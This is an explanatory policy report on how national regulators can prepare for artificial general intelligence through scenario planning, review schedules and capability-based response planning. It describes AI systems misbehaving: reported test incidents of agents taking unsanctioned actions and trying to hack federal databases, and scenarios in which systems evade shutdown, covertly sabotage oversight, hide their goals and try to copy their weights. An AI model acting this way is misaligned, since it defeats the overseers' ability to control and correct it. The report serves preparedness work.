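# How National Regulators Can Prepare for Artificial General Intelligence

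## What would a regulator be preparing for, and what does the planning consist of?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. The companies with the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, openly aim to build AGI and have invested billions in it, according to *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a study of possible futures by the British Government Office for Science. Experts disagree about when the companies will succeed, and some doubt that current methods can produce AGI. A government that prepares for AGI decides in advance what its public bodies would need to know, what the law would let them do and which of them would act.

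Much of this work falls to regulators, which are public bodies with legal powers over firms in one country. For example, a financial supervisor can fine a bank, and a medicines agency can take a drug off the market. Most of the regulators that now deal with AI existed long before they took on that responsibility.

### What counts as AGI

The definition above is close to the one in OpenAI's charter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, adopts it because it is based on measurable task performance. The review also lists seven alternatives, one of which reserves the term for systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development, so that each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

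The first kind of AGI would require a regulator to plan for change across the whole economy. Banks, hospitals and law firms hand over work to AI systems, and the evidence appears in hiring, productivity and complaints. Useful preparations include writing new licensing rules for professions and employing supervisors who understand automated firms. Under the research definition, AGI arrives inside a handful of companies, possibly before they sell anything. The regulator then needs access to those companies and its own staff who can interpret their test results, and it may have little time. Thorough preparation for one kind of AGI could leave a country almost unprepared for the other.

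Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also depend on how it is defined. In one survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date moved by 69 years when the question changed from what machines could do to the full automation of labour. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with their definition of AGI and the lead time they thought they had.

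Regulators can make contingency plans for AGI without an agreed definition of it. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities in hacking or biology may arrive before AGI on any definition, and a regulator can attach its measures to each of those abilities. The Government Office for Science advises policymakers against focusing too much on the AGI threshold, since it has no agreed definition and AI could transform society well before anyone reaches it. Viscount Camrose argued in a House of Lords debate in January 2026 that without a common, internationally accepted definition, regulation will always lag behind capability (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). He has a point about treaties and statutes, because a legal duty needs a clear scope.

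### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments that people may mean when they say AGI will "arrive". The first is when a system has the capability, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is deployment, when firms build the capability into widely used products and everyday work. The third is when society has changed enough for effects to show in productivity, employment or national security.

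The gaps between these moments can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before it raised productivity across the sector. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and Sarma and colleagues caution that capable AI systems might speed up their own deployment. So an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 and a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 could both be right.

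The distinction determines when a regulator should start preparing. Labour and education policy can follow observed economic effects, which leave more time to adjust. Security measures have to follow capability, because a system can do harm before it goes on sale, even during testing. In July 2026, two developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

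### Who does the preparing

Four kinds of public body share this work. A sector regulator has powers over the firms in its field, such as banks or telecoms operators. A ministry sets policy, drafts legislation and secures funding, but usually leaves day-to-day enforcement to others. An AI testing institute has the technical staff to assess what a model can do, but the British institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. An emergency-management body coordinates the response when a crisis affects several departments. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the United States create a special unit of this kind for AI, and points to the White House office that coordinates pandemic planning.

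Very few countries have placed these functions in a single body. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the European Union, and found 144 bodies with some part in governing general-purpose AI. Ministries and departments account for 53 and sector regulators for 33. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those are testing or safety institutes with no enforcement powers. Of the 31 bodies that governments created specially for AI, four have enforcement powers, and one of those four, in Kenya, has only been proposed in a bill.

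Much of this is due to convenience, because a financial supervisor already has authority over banks and can impose a duty concerning AI without waiting for a new law. Politics matters too. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the British government told the Lords in January 2026 that existing expert regulators will regulate AI, drawing on the AI Security Institute's findings. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* reports that the US federal framework of March 2026 explicitly opposes a new federal AI regulator. Other governments rely on different instruments. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes a comprehensive AI statute in South Korea and heavy use of industry guidance in Japan and Singapore.

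Even the EU's AI Act, a single law for 27 countries, has many enforcers because it lets each member state design its own supervision. The ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* lists 72 regulatory bodies across 30 European countries. Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that nine countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, have given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. France plans to involve 14 bodies. According to Króliński's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (2026), only Poland and Lithuania have chosen just one market surveillance authority, and only Poland is building a new institution for the purpose.

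The Polish government's case for a single AI commission rests mainly on staffing. AI specialists are scarce, so it would be wasteful for every regulator to recruit its own team, and the agencies would end up bidding against one another for the same few experts. The drawback is that one body has to understand AI in hospitals, banks, schools and police forces. To address this, Poland plans to give the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms authorities seats on the commission. Because of budget pressure, the draft law of February 2026 places the commission's staff in the digital ministry, which weakens its independence.

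Scattered responsibility is a bigger problem for AGI than for ordinary AI products. A financial supervisor has power only over licensed financial firms. Its rules cover the events their drafters anticipated, and Schwab and colleagues observe that an AI failure may trigger no duty at all if it involves no suspicious transaction, data breach or service outage. The companies that build frontier models are also mostly American or Chinese, so most national regulators have to prepare for systems whose makers they cannot license. Someone has to establish in advance who leads and whom they have power over.

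### The planning cycle

The planning has five steps, and a scenario from Wasil and colleagues shows how they connect. An AI company uses its newest model to speed up its own research tenfold. Safety staff fear that the model may soon be able to hack its way out of the company's secure systems. This would be a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Some employees want to warn the government but do not know whom to call.

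1. Build scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, which officials use to test plans and do not offer as a prediction. They need several (the British government has five for 2030), different enough to put strain on different parts of the plan.

2. Derive the response capabilities. A response capability is something a government can do in a crisis, such as ordering a model withdrawn. Officials work through each scenario, note what they would have to be able to do, and compare that with what they can do today. The employees with nobody to call point to an obvious gap, and Wasil and colleagues recommend hotlines with staff who can recognise an AI emergency. They also propose regular government interviews with developers' employees, and auditors inside the companies.

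3. Choose indicators and triggers. An indicator is something observable that officials track over time. A trigger is a value or event that obliges them to move, either by reopening the plan or by carrying out a measure they have already chosen. Sarma and colleagues suggest, as one trigger for rethinking, the point at which AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own.

4. Rehearse. Officials act out the scenario against the clock. A drill on the runaway research model might reveal that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, or that the power to order a shutdown does not reach a foreign company's data centre. On paper both faults are easy to miss.

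5. Review. At fixed dates, and whenever a trigger fires, officials re-examine the scenarios and everything that rests on them. The British government wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in 2025 and replaced them in June 2026.

When the fourth step reveals faults, officials return to the second, and a review can send them back to the first. Some measures will be worth taking in nearly every scenario. Planners call these no-regret measures, and a government can start on them at once. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a description of its research programme on AGI, argues for starting early because the tools and plans needed in a crisis have to exist long before it begins.

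### How this differs from forecasting, product rules and a ban

A forecast is an estimate of when something will happen or how likely it is. Scenario planners can leave that estimate out, and the Government Office for Science deliberately excluded the likelihood of its scenarios from the scope of its work. Forecasts still help planners decide which futures deserve a scenario, but on their own they give an official little to act on. Sarma and colleagues note that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening is not enough to work out whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance.

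Ordinary rules on AI products apply however AI develops. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the provider of a high-risk system must document it, arrange for human oversight and monitor its performance once it is on the market. A preparedness plan, by contrast, consists largely of measures held in reserve for conditions that may never arise. The reports that companies file under ordinary rules can supply the plan's indicators.

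A ban is meant to keep the technology from existing. In January 2026, members of the House of Lords called for an international moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and a minister dismissed the idea (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). A planner need not take a side on a moratorium. The plan may well include a power to halt a dangerous training run, and a country that joined a moratorium would still want to know what to do if another country broke it.

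### Planning without an agreed probability

Regulators may need to plan before experts agree on the odds, because that agreement may not come in time. AGI is a case of deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

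Officials who disagree about how likely a scenario is can still agree on some of the preparations for it. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent damage worth B in the one scenario that calls for it. On a simple cost-benefit calculation, the measure is worth having if the probability of that scenario is greater than C/B. To use invented figures, an emergency contact system that costs £1 million and would prevent £100 million of damage has a threshold of 1 per cent, so an official who puts the probability at 3 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 40 per cent can both support it. If the system cost £20 million, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and only the colleague would have reason to support it. It therefore makes sense to buy cheap measures early and to hold expensive ones until a trigger is met, by which time there should be more evidence.

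Defence planners have worked in roughly this way for decades. They prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. Sarma and colleagues want AI planners to apply the same tests, choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and require preparation. Wasil and colleagues also ask that scenarios be plausible rather than certain. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* adds that a policy officials have tested against several scenarios is more likely to hold up when conditions change.

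Somebody still has to judge which futures are plausible enough to include, and without probabilities it is hard to say where to end the list or how to divide a limited budget among them. Tracking indicators is useful because new evidence can rule out some futures and make others look nearer, even if it never yields a probability that everyone accepts. The Government Office for Science is therefore not quite right that more data cannot resolve uncertainty of this kind.

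Some critics think this planning is premature, because AGI is too vague a concept and perhaps too distant for officials to plan for usefully. Others think it is too weak, because a government that waits for a trigger before acting may wait until nobody can stop the system. Still others object that it takes staff, money and political attention away from harms that regulators could deal with now.

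## How are AI scenarios built, and how often should they be reviewed?

Planners who do not assign probabilities to scenarios need another way to choose which ones to write up. The UK Government Office for Science has published its method in enough detail for regulators in other countries to copy.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The office developed its first set of scenarios in 2023, in four stages. It consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government, ran workshops, and used morphological analysis, a technique for working out which values of several variables can plausibly occur together.

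1. Choose the critical uncertainties. These are factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are also very hard to foresee. The office chose five: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

2. Give each uncertainty an axis. The two ends are extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On the current security axis, for example, AI systems at one end often evade human control. At the other end they act as intended and people can follow their reasoning.

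3. Narrow the field. Five axes with two ends each produce 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against the outcomes on every other axis, which makes 40 pairs. If two outcomes cannot coexist, all eight combinations that contain the pair drop out, so a few judgements go a long way. Thirteen combinations survived, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

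4. Write a full narrative for each of the five.

The vote did not consider likelihood, so experts could choose a future they thought improbable if planners would learn from it. The consistency check deserves more suspicion because it depends on how well the team understands AI at the time, and nobody will plan for a combination the team rules out as incoherent.

In 2026 the office kept the method but used six uncertainties, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each one. The scores are relative to what is plausible by 2030. A 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than that of 2026, and a 5 for labour displacement means AI mostly replaces workers.

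| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These are the scores in the narratives. An annex to the same publication puts Slow Burn's access score at 2.

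### The five futures of June 2026

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short and current designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code but still needs people to step in occasionally, and it does poorly on open-ended work. A market correction in 2028 wipes out many start-ups. Companies give AI little autonomy, partly for fear of legal liability, and the people who lose their jobs are mainly junior staff.

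AI is no more capable in Open Frontier, but the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have almost caught up with the proprietary ones. Businesses get cheap AI, and so do criminals and hostile states, which can automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of a system altogether. Some of these systems have coordinated large numbers of copies, gathered resources and evaded shutdown. The British set therefore includes loss of control in a future where AI progress has slowed and capability is at the lowest level in the set.

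In both of the next two scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents have led allied countries to adopt common safety standards, people stay involved in most decisions, and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market. Firms automate whole roles, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit leaves Britain.

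A regulator can therefore infer fairly little about its future workload from AI capability alone. A data protection authority or a financial supervisor would need quite different staff in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, even though the same AI is on sale in both.

### Take-Off

The Take-Off scenario starts in 2029. AI companies have automated their own research, and the leading systems outperform human experts at nearly every cognitive task. These systems learn continuously, almost never make errors and coordinate faster than people can supervise. Scientists make decades' worth of discoveries in a few years.

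In this scenario, the leading American companies belong to a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems. The US government uses them first. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. China has nationalised its AI sector and is close behind. The rivalry is as tense as the Cold War, and safety has become a low priority.

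During training, the leading system has picked up the goals of resisting human control and gaining influence, which its developers never intended and do not notice. They dismiss the warnings and give it control over critical systems because they fear falling behind. The system covertly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to an outside server. But the incidents look isolated or spurious, the fixes appear to work, and nobody can verify the system's reasoning any more.

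In one scenario, people sign off on recommendations they barely understand, and unemployment rises above recession levels while growth matches that of the post-war boom. Looking ahead to 2040, the Government Office for Science suggests that AI systems could take extreme measures to keep or extend their power, such as disrupting national infrastructure or manipulating powerful people. In the most extreme case, humanity's existence would be at risk.

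A British regulator in this story would see the most advanced system months after the Americans, so it would always be testing a model that the developers had already surpassed. The evidence it received would also be mildly reassuring. Readers know about the hidden goals only from the narration. Anyone who uses Take-Off to test a plan should keep those goals from the participants, who would otherwise solve a much easier problem than the one they would really face.

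### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The Government Office for Science prepared its first set of AI scenarios in a hurry for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. In *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the office warned that parts of the work might soon become dated.

Officials revisited the five uncertainties and decided they still covered the main questions, but made a few changes in response to peer reviewers. They made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. They moved constraints such as computing power from ownership to capability, which those constraints affect more directly. They also changed "safety" to "security". The office rewrote the evidence behind every uncertainty from scratch.

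Four of the five scenarios are based on earlier ones. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn because the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. AI "Wild West" became Open Frontier, with more attention to the benefits of open models. AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy, and its adoption score rose from 3 to 5 because such widespread job losses would require a great many firms to adopt AI. Take-Off combines two older scenarios, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge and Unpredictable Advanced AI.

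That merger made room for Augmented Growth, an entirely new scenario. In 2023 the office deliberately left out any largely favourable future, and none of its scenarios scored above 3 for global cooperation. Officials who test plans only against bad futures may never consider what a regulator should do if things go fairly well, such as how to check that other countries are following an agreed standard.

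The most important revision for AGI planning was the replacement of Knife's Edge with Take-Off as the high-capability scenario. Knife's Edge described a system so general that nobody could evaluate it for every use, and it scored 4 out of 5 for safety. Take-Off scores 1, and its leading system is working against the people in charge of it. A regulator that had prepared for Knife's Edge would have invested in better testing, but for Take-Off it would also need a way to contain a system that passes the tests.

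Several developments prompted the rewrite. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of software tasks that leading models can complete on their own about half the time. According to the Government Office for Science, that length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, and the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that cost far less to train than its Western competitors. American policy also shifted its emphasis from safety to growth.

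### What the British scenarios leave out

The office does not assign likelihoods to its scenarios, so users have to judge these themselves, and may do so without noticing. Someone who sees five scenarios side by side can easily assume that each has a one-in-five chance, or settle on the middle one, though the office intended neither.

When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for health and care, it openly took highly capable AI as given and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and AI specialists about whether the results were credible and complete. Using only three scenarios saved effort, but it left out Open Frontier, in which criminals get the most help from freely available models and hospitals would be an obvious target.

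The office also wrote its scenarios "policy off", meaning that the British government takes no new action in them. A team testing whether a licensing power would help needs a future without that power, otherwise it might count the effects twice. But the scenarios contain nobody in a regulator's position, so a regulator cannot learn from them how companies would respond to an investigation, or whether they would move a product abroad to avoid one. The Government Office for Science conceded in the first report that it would be implausible for a government to do nothing before 2030.

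The rule is also hard to follow consistently. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the Five Eyes countries, including Britain, have agreed on shared safety standards.

A third omission, which seems more serious for AGI, is a scenario in which a company builds very powerful AI and mostly keeps it in-house. The office generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely adopted, although it acknowledges that law, cost or restricted access could prevent this. Every scenario in the table with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. If a company did keep such AI in-house, sector regulators would have few complaints and little market data to go on, so they should probably write that scenario themselves.

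### The OECD's four trajectories

Some planners prefer to start with the technology alone. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, describes four paths that AI capabilities might take.

- In Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 closely resembles that of 2025. The historical comparison is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.
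- In Progress Slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. Antibiotic discovery slowed in a similar way after the 1960s, once researchers had made the easy finds.
- In Progress Continues, AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month, though it still learns poorly from experience.
- In Progress Accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all abilities. AGI and superintelligence appear as two variants of this path.

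Hobbs and colleagues rate each path on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Like the British office, the researchers assign no probabilities, and they conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four paths. The two publications describe the robots in their fastest scenarios in almost identical words, so they are not quite independent opinions.

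The OECD paper is easier to check against events because its scenarios include numbers. For Progress Stalls, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete would double once more and then stop growing, which gives software tasks of 4 hours in 2030 at a 50 per cent success rate. The British office's figure for February 2026, when the OECD published the paper, is 12 hours. The slowest scenario was already out of date for software by then, because the analysis used evidence only up to October 2025. A regulator that relied on it to postpone work on AI hacking would have been wrong from the start, though the scenario could still hold for robotics or social skills.

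### Scenarios that regulators have made for themselves

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, used a much simpler method than the government's for its *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*. Agentic AI systems use tools and act with some independence. The ICO chose two uncertainties, how capable agents are and how widely they are adopted, and combined the high and low ends of each into four scenarios covering the next two to five years.

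The most useful part is what each future would mean for the ICO's own caseload:

- With weak agents that few people use, it gets a modest number of complaints, mostly about organisations that gave agents unsuitable tasks.
- With weak agents that everybody uses, errors and data breaches are routine and the demand for intervention is high.
- With capable agents that few people use, cases are rare, but no two are alike and each is likely to be complex.
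- With capable agents everywhere, agents come up in everyday casework, investigations are very complex, and mistakes are hard to find among so much activity.

Adoption largely determines how many cases a regulator gets, and capability largely determines how difficult they are. A manager could start a staffing plan on that basis, with more caseworkers if adoption is widespread and more technical specialists if agents are capable. The scenario with capable agents and few users also covers, on a smaller scale, the combination missing from the British government's scenarios.

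The ICO says explicitly that even its most advanced scenario does not involve AGI. It does not assume that agents will radically advance AI research, and in its high-capability scenarios it assumes that developers have made progress in controlling their systems. These limits are sensible for a data protection authority looking a few years ahead, but they exclude the situations in which existing casework would be least useful as a guide.

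The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, commissioned a long-term review from Sheldon Mills. *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* concludes that AI could reshape the sector by 2030, as services run by people give way to services that customers delegate to AI. One in five British adults is already open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. A summary by the law firm CMS, *The Mills Review*, reports that the review drew on more than 140 written submissions and found the existing rules broadly sound but likely to come under strain as AI becomes more autonomous.

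*The Mills Review* states flatly that AI will transform retail finance by 2030 and beyond, and it gives the FCA's board seven recommendations. A board can act more readily on one expected direction than on four alternatives. But if progress slowed, as it does in the Slow Burn scenario, the FCA would have to work out which recommendations still made sense.

### Review by the calendar or after events

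All these exercises go out of date, and METR's figures give a rough idea of how fast. The length of task AI can complete grew from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months, doubling about every three months. At that pace, it grows roughly fifteenfold between annual reviews and doubles between quarterly ones. The Government Office for Science also cites a slower, longer-run rate of one doubling every seven months, which would still more than triple task length in a year. The measure covers well-defined tasks at a modest level of reliability, so it overstates how quickly daily work changes.

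An annual review is plenty if AGI is decades away, but if it might arrive in two or three years, a government would have only two or three annual reviews before then, and it needs time after each one to pass laws and hire people. Officials who cannot agree on the date should schedule reviews for the shorter timeline, because an unnecessary review does much less harm than a missed one.

Few public bodies move that fast. The two British sets of scenarios are about two and a half years apart. The ICO started an annual series on emerging technologies in 2022 and publishes separate, longer studies of technologies that raise especially difficult problems. It published one on agentic AI in January 2026. In the ICO's *AI'll get that* (2026), which announced the study, a senior official promised to monitor developments throughout the year. Monitoring continuously between scheduled studies is a cheap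 way to improve on the studies alone.

The US defence department has a tighter schedule, at least in law. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, required the defence secretary to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. An earlier bill had called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. It must analyse the technologies that could lead to AGI over several time horizons, assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and work out how commanders could override AI systems. The law requires a meeting at least every three months and a report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public. The committee expires on 31 December 2027.

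Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material by 30 June 2026 showing that the department had set up the committee or that it had met. The department may have done both, since the law does not require it to announce either step. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and depending on its start date, it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its very senior members will delegate the work to subordinates who can draft a report but cannot settle a policy dispute. They also note that the committee has no set tasks for its last eleven months, when it could be updating its findings.

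In June, a member of Congress submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) that would make the department's chief AI officer responsible for preparing the department for AGI, as part of a permanent set of activities.

Other reviews begin because something has gone wrong. President Trump named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026, after AI agents went rogue and tried to hack into federal databases, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the federal government's responsibilities, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. A review prompted by an alarming event can get a president's attention, which a scheduled review rarely does. But work starts only after the incident, and the reviewers will naturally concentrate on the kind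 of failure they have just seen.

Reviews triggered by incidents could fail entirely in the Take-Off scenario, because its warning signs look minor and officials waiting for an unmistakable incident would never start a review. A fixed review date protects against this by requiring somebody to look at the evidence even when little seems to have happened. It doesn't help with a sudden advance the week after a review, so a regulator has good reason to use both scheduled and incident-triggered reviews.

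The main objection to frequent reviews is the work involved. The British office needed new research, expert workshops and peer review to rewrite its scenarios, and no regulator could do that every three months. A quarterly check can be far smaller. One or two analysts compare the latest figures with those in each scenario, which is as simple as comparing METR's 12 hours with the OECD's 4. If a figure has moved outside a scenario's range, or a serious incident has occurred, they call for a full review. Otherwise the full review happens on schedule, perhaps once a year.

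Analysts need to decide in advance which figures to watch. Britain's Government Office for Science encourages policy teams to ask, for each scenario, what they would have to measure to tell whether they were heading towards it. One possible measure is the length of the software projects AI can complete, and Sarma and colleagues suggest several weeks as the trigger. In June 2026 the office already saw early signs that AI was approaching tasks of that length, so a regulator using that trigger would have had reason to prepare its next full review then.

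## How does a regulator turn scenarios into powers, staff and rehearsed plans?

Governments have a standard method for deciding which emergencies to prepare for. Officials estimate the likelihood and impact of each risk, rank the risks on both, and prepare for the highest-ranked first. British officials do this in the National Security Risk Assessment and publish a shorter version as the National Risk Register. The method suits floods and industrial accidents because officials can estimate how often they happen from past events, which they can't do for AGI.

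### Risk registers and their limits

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that the British assessment's rules exclude the kind of risk that advanced AI poses, because officials leave out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk they judge less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The paper takes these limits from publications of 2018 and 2021, and the government has since loosened the two-year limit. The 2023 register covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but still only two for malicious attacks.

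The time limit probably matters more than the likelihood floor. An official might see a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 2,000 a year, fifty times the floor, so the risk is likely enough to qualify. But if the official expects nearly all of the risk to fall in the second decade, the time limit excludes it from the assessment.

Even with a longer time limit, officials would still struggle to rank AI against other risks. Two experts could agree on how much harm an AI disaster would do, but one could put its likelihood at 1 in 10,000 a year and the other at 1 in 100. Their estimates of expected harm would then differ by a factor of 100, so AI would rank near the bottom or the top of the list depending on which expert the officials asked.

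The British register also treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than an acute one, an event that needs an emergency response. This makes some sense for fraud and hacking, which AI adds to and other officials already deal with. But it is a poor fit for an escaped AI agent, which somebody would have to respond to within hours.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the classification leaves Britain with only one active route for preparing for sudden AI crises, the National Capabilities Assessment. In this assessment, the Cabinet Office checks how well the government could respond to many kinds of emergency. The 2026 round covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities and, for the first time, included a red team, a group that looks for flaws in a plan. No department is yet responsible for working out what AI crises would add to those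 23.

### Covid-19 as a test of the method

An influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, so officials had foreseen roughly the right kind of disaster, but they had the details wrong. Mengesha and colleagues blame the failed response on preparations that did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the infection. The 2017 register listed new infectious diseases separately from influenza, but with a likely toll of no more than 100 deaths in an outbreak.

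The government had rehearsed as well. In Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, ministers and officials spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic, and the organisers concluded that the country could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe one. Earlier that year, in Exercise Alice, health officials worked through an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. They asked for a comparison of quarantine and self-isolation for contacts of a case, including those without symptoms.

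Four years before the pandemic, some officials had therefore considered the problem that later caused the influenza plan to fail. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and ministers all but abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. The inquiry also found that the government had not learned enough from its own exercises. It recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios, creating a single independent body for preparedness, and holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published results.

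The influenza plan shows the risk of preparing for AI by planning in detail for only one scenario, even a likely one. The exercises show why a regulator that finds a gap while rehearsing an AI crisis needs to make someone responsible for closing it by a set date. Otherwise, the rehearsal will have achieved very little.

### Planning by response capability

American defence and homeland security planners use a varied set of scenarios to identify the response capabilities they need. They favour capabilities that are useful in many scenarios, so they do not have to decide which scenario is most likely.

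The choice of scenarios still matters a lot. The US Department of Homeland Security derived its 2007 Target Capabilities List from 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of them involved terrorism, so the list focused heavily on terrorism, and the scenarios continued to shape it long after the threats had changed.

Early work on AI emergencies used a handful of scenarios that researchers had picked themselves. Wasil and colleagues wrote three in 2024, about loss of control, the theft of a powerful model and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. For each, they examined how the US government would detect and respond to the threat, and where it would fall short. They noted that AI risks were missing from the National Preparedness Report, and recommended formal plans for specific scenarios, regular drills and a clearer division of duties between agencies. These ideas are still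 sound, but a government cannot learn from three scenarios which capabilities would be useful across thirty.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore build their scenarios systematically from four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They divide each class along three yes-or-no axes. For cyberattacks, the axes are whether somebody intended the harm, whether few or many actors have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The researchers then look for a published scenario to fit each of the eight combinations in a class. Four classes would make 32 scenarios, though the finished library has 28 by one count in the paper and 29 by another.

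When several scenarios fit the same combination, the library includes only the most severe one. That is reasonable for emergency planning, but it means a regulator should not use the library to judge how often it would need a capability in everyday incidents.

Each response capability consists of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. There are 65 of them. Raters then assess every capability in every scenario on five criteria, of which three are gates with a yes-or-no answer:

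- Applicable: the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- Deployable: a generally competent government could improvise it in time, without specific preparation.
- Necessary: the response fails without it, because nothing else can realistically take its place.
- Effectiveness, from 1 to 3: a 1 is no better than doing nothing, and a 3 changes the course of the crisis.
- Externalities, from 1 to 3: a 1 costs only money and effort, and a 3 does harm that lasts for years or falls on people whom the crisis barely threatened.

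A measure's rating can depend on when it is used. An order to disconnect a server is much more effective an hour after an AI agent arrives there than a week later. Raters therefore go through the scenario step by step and stop at the first point where the measure is needed, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the measure could still reach its target.

To identify no-regret measures, the planner counts the scenarios in which each capability is applicable, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for externalities. The planner then divides that count by the total number of scenarios. A capability with a share near 1 is worth having in almost any scenario in the library.

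Counting all scenarios equally avoids arguments about probabilities but gives the people who assemble the library a lot of influence. If they added ten more cyberattack scenarios, defences against cyberattacks would rise in the ranking. The rule also leaves out the price of a capability, since a capability whose only cost is financial gets the best possible score for externalities. A regulator with a limited budget still has to compare costs with benefits afterwards.

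### A small matrix worked by hand

The matrix below is an illustration with invented ratings. It has three scenarios:

- Escape: an unreleased model copies itself to rented servers in a domestic data centre.
- Attack: criminals use a freely downloadable model to attack several banks at once.
- Faulty update: a developer changes a popular model, and AI agents at thousands of firms start to make wrong payments.

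| Response capability | Escape | Attack | Faulty update | No-regret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene agencies and companies under a named lead | E 2, X 1 | E 2, X 1 | E 2, X 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Order a data centre to disconnect servers | E 3, X 2 | E 2, X 3 | Not applicable | 1 of 3 |
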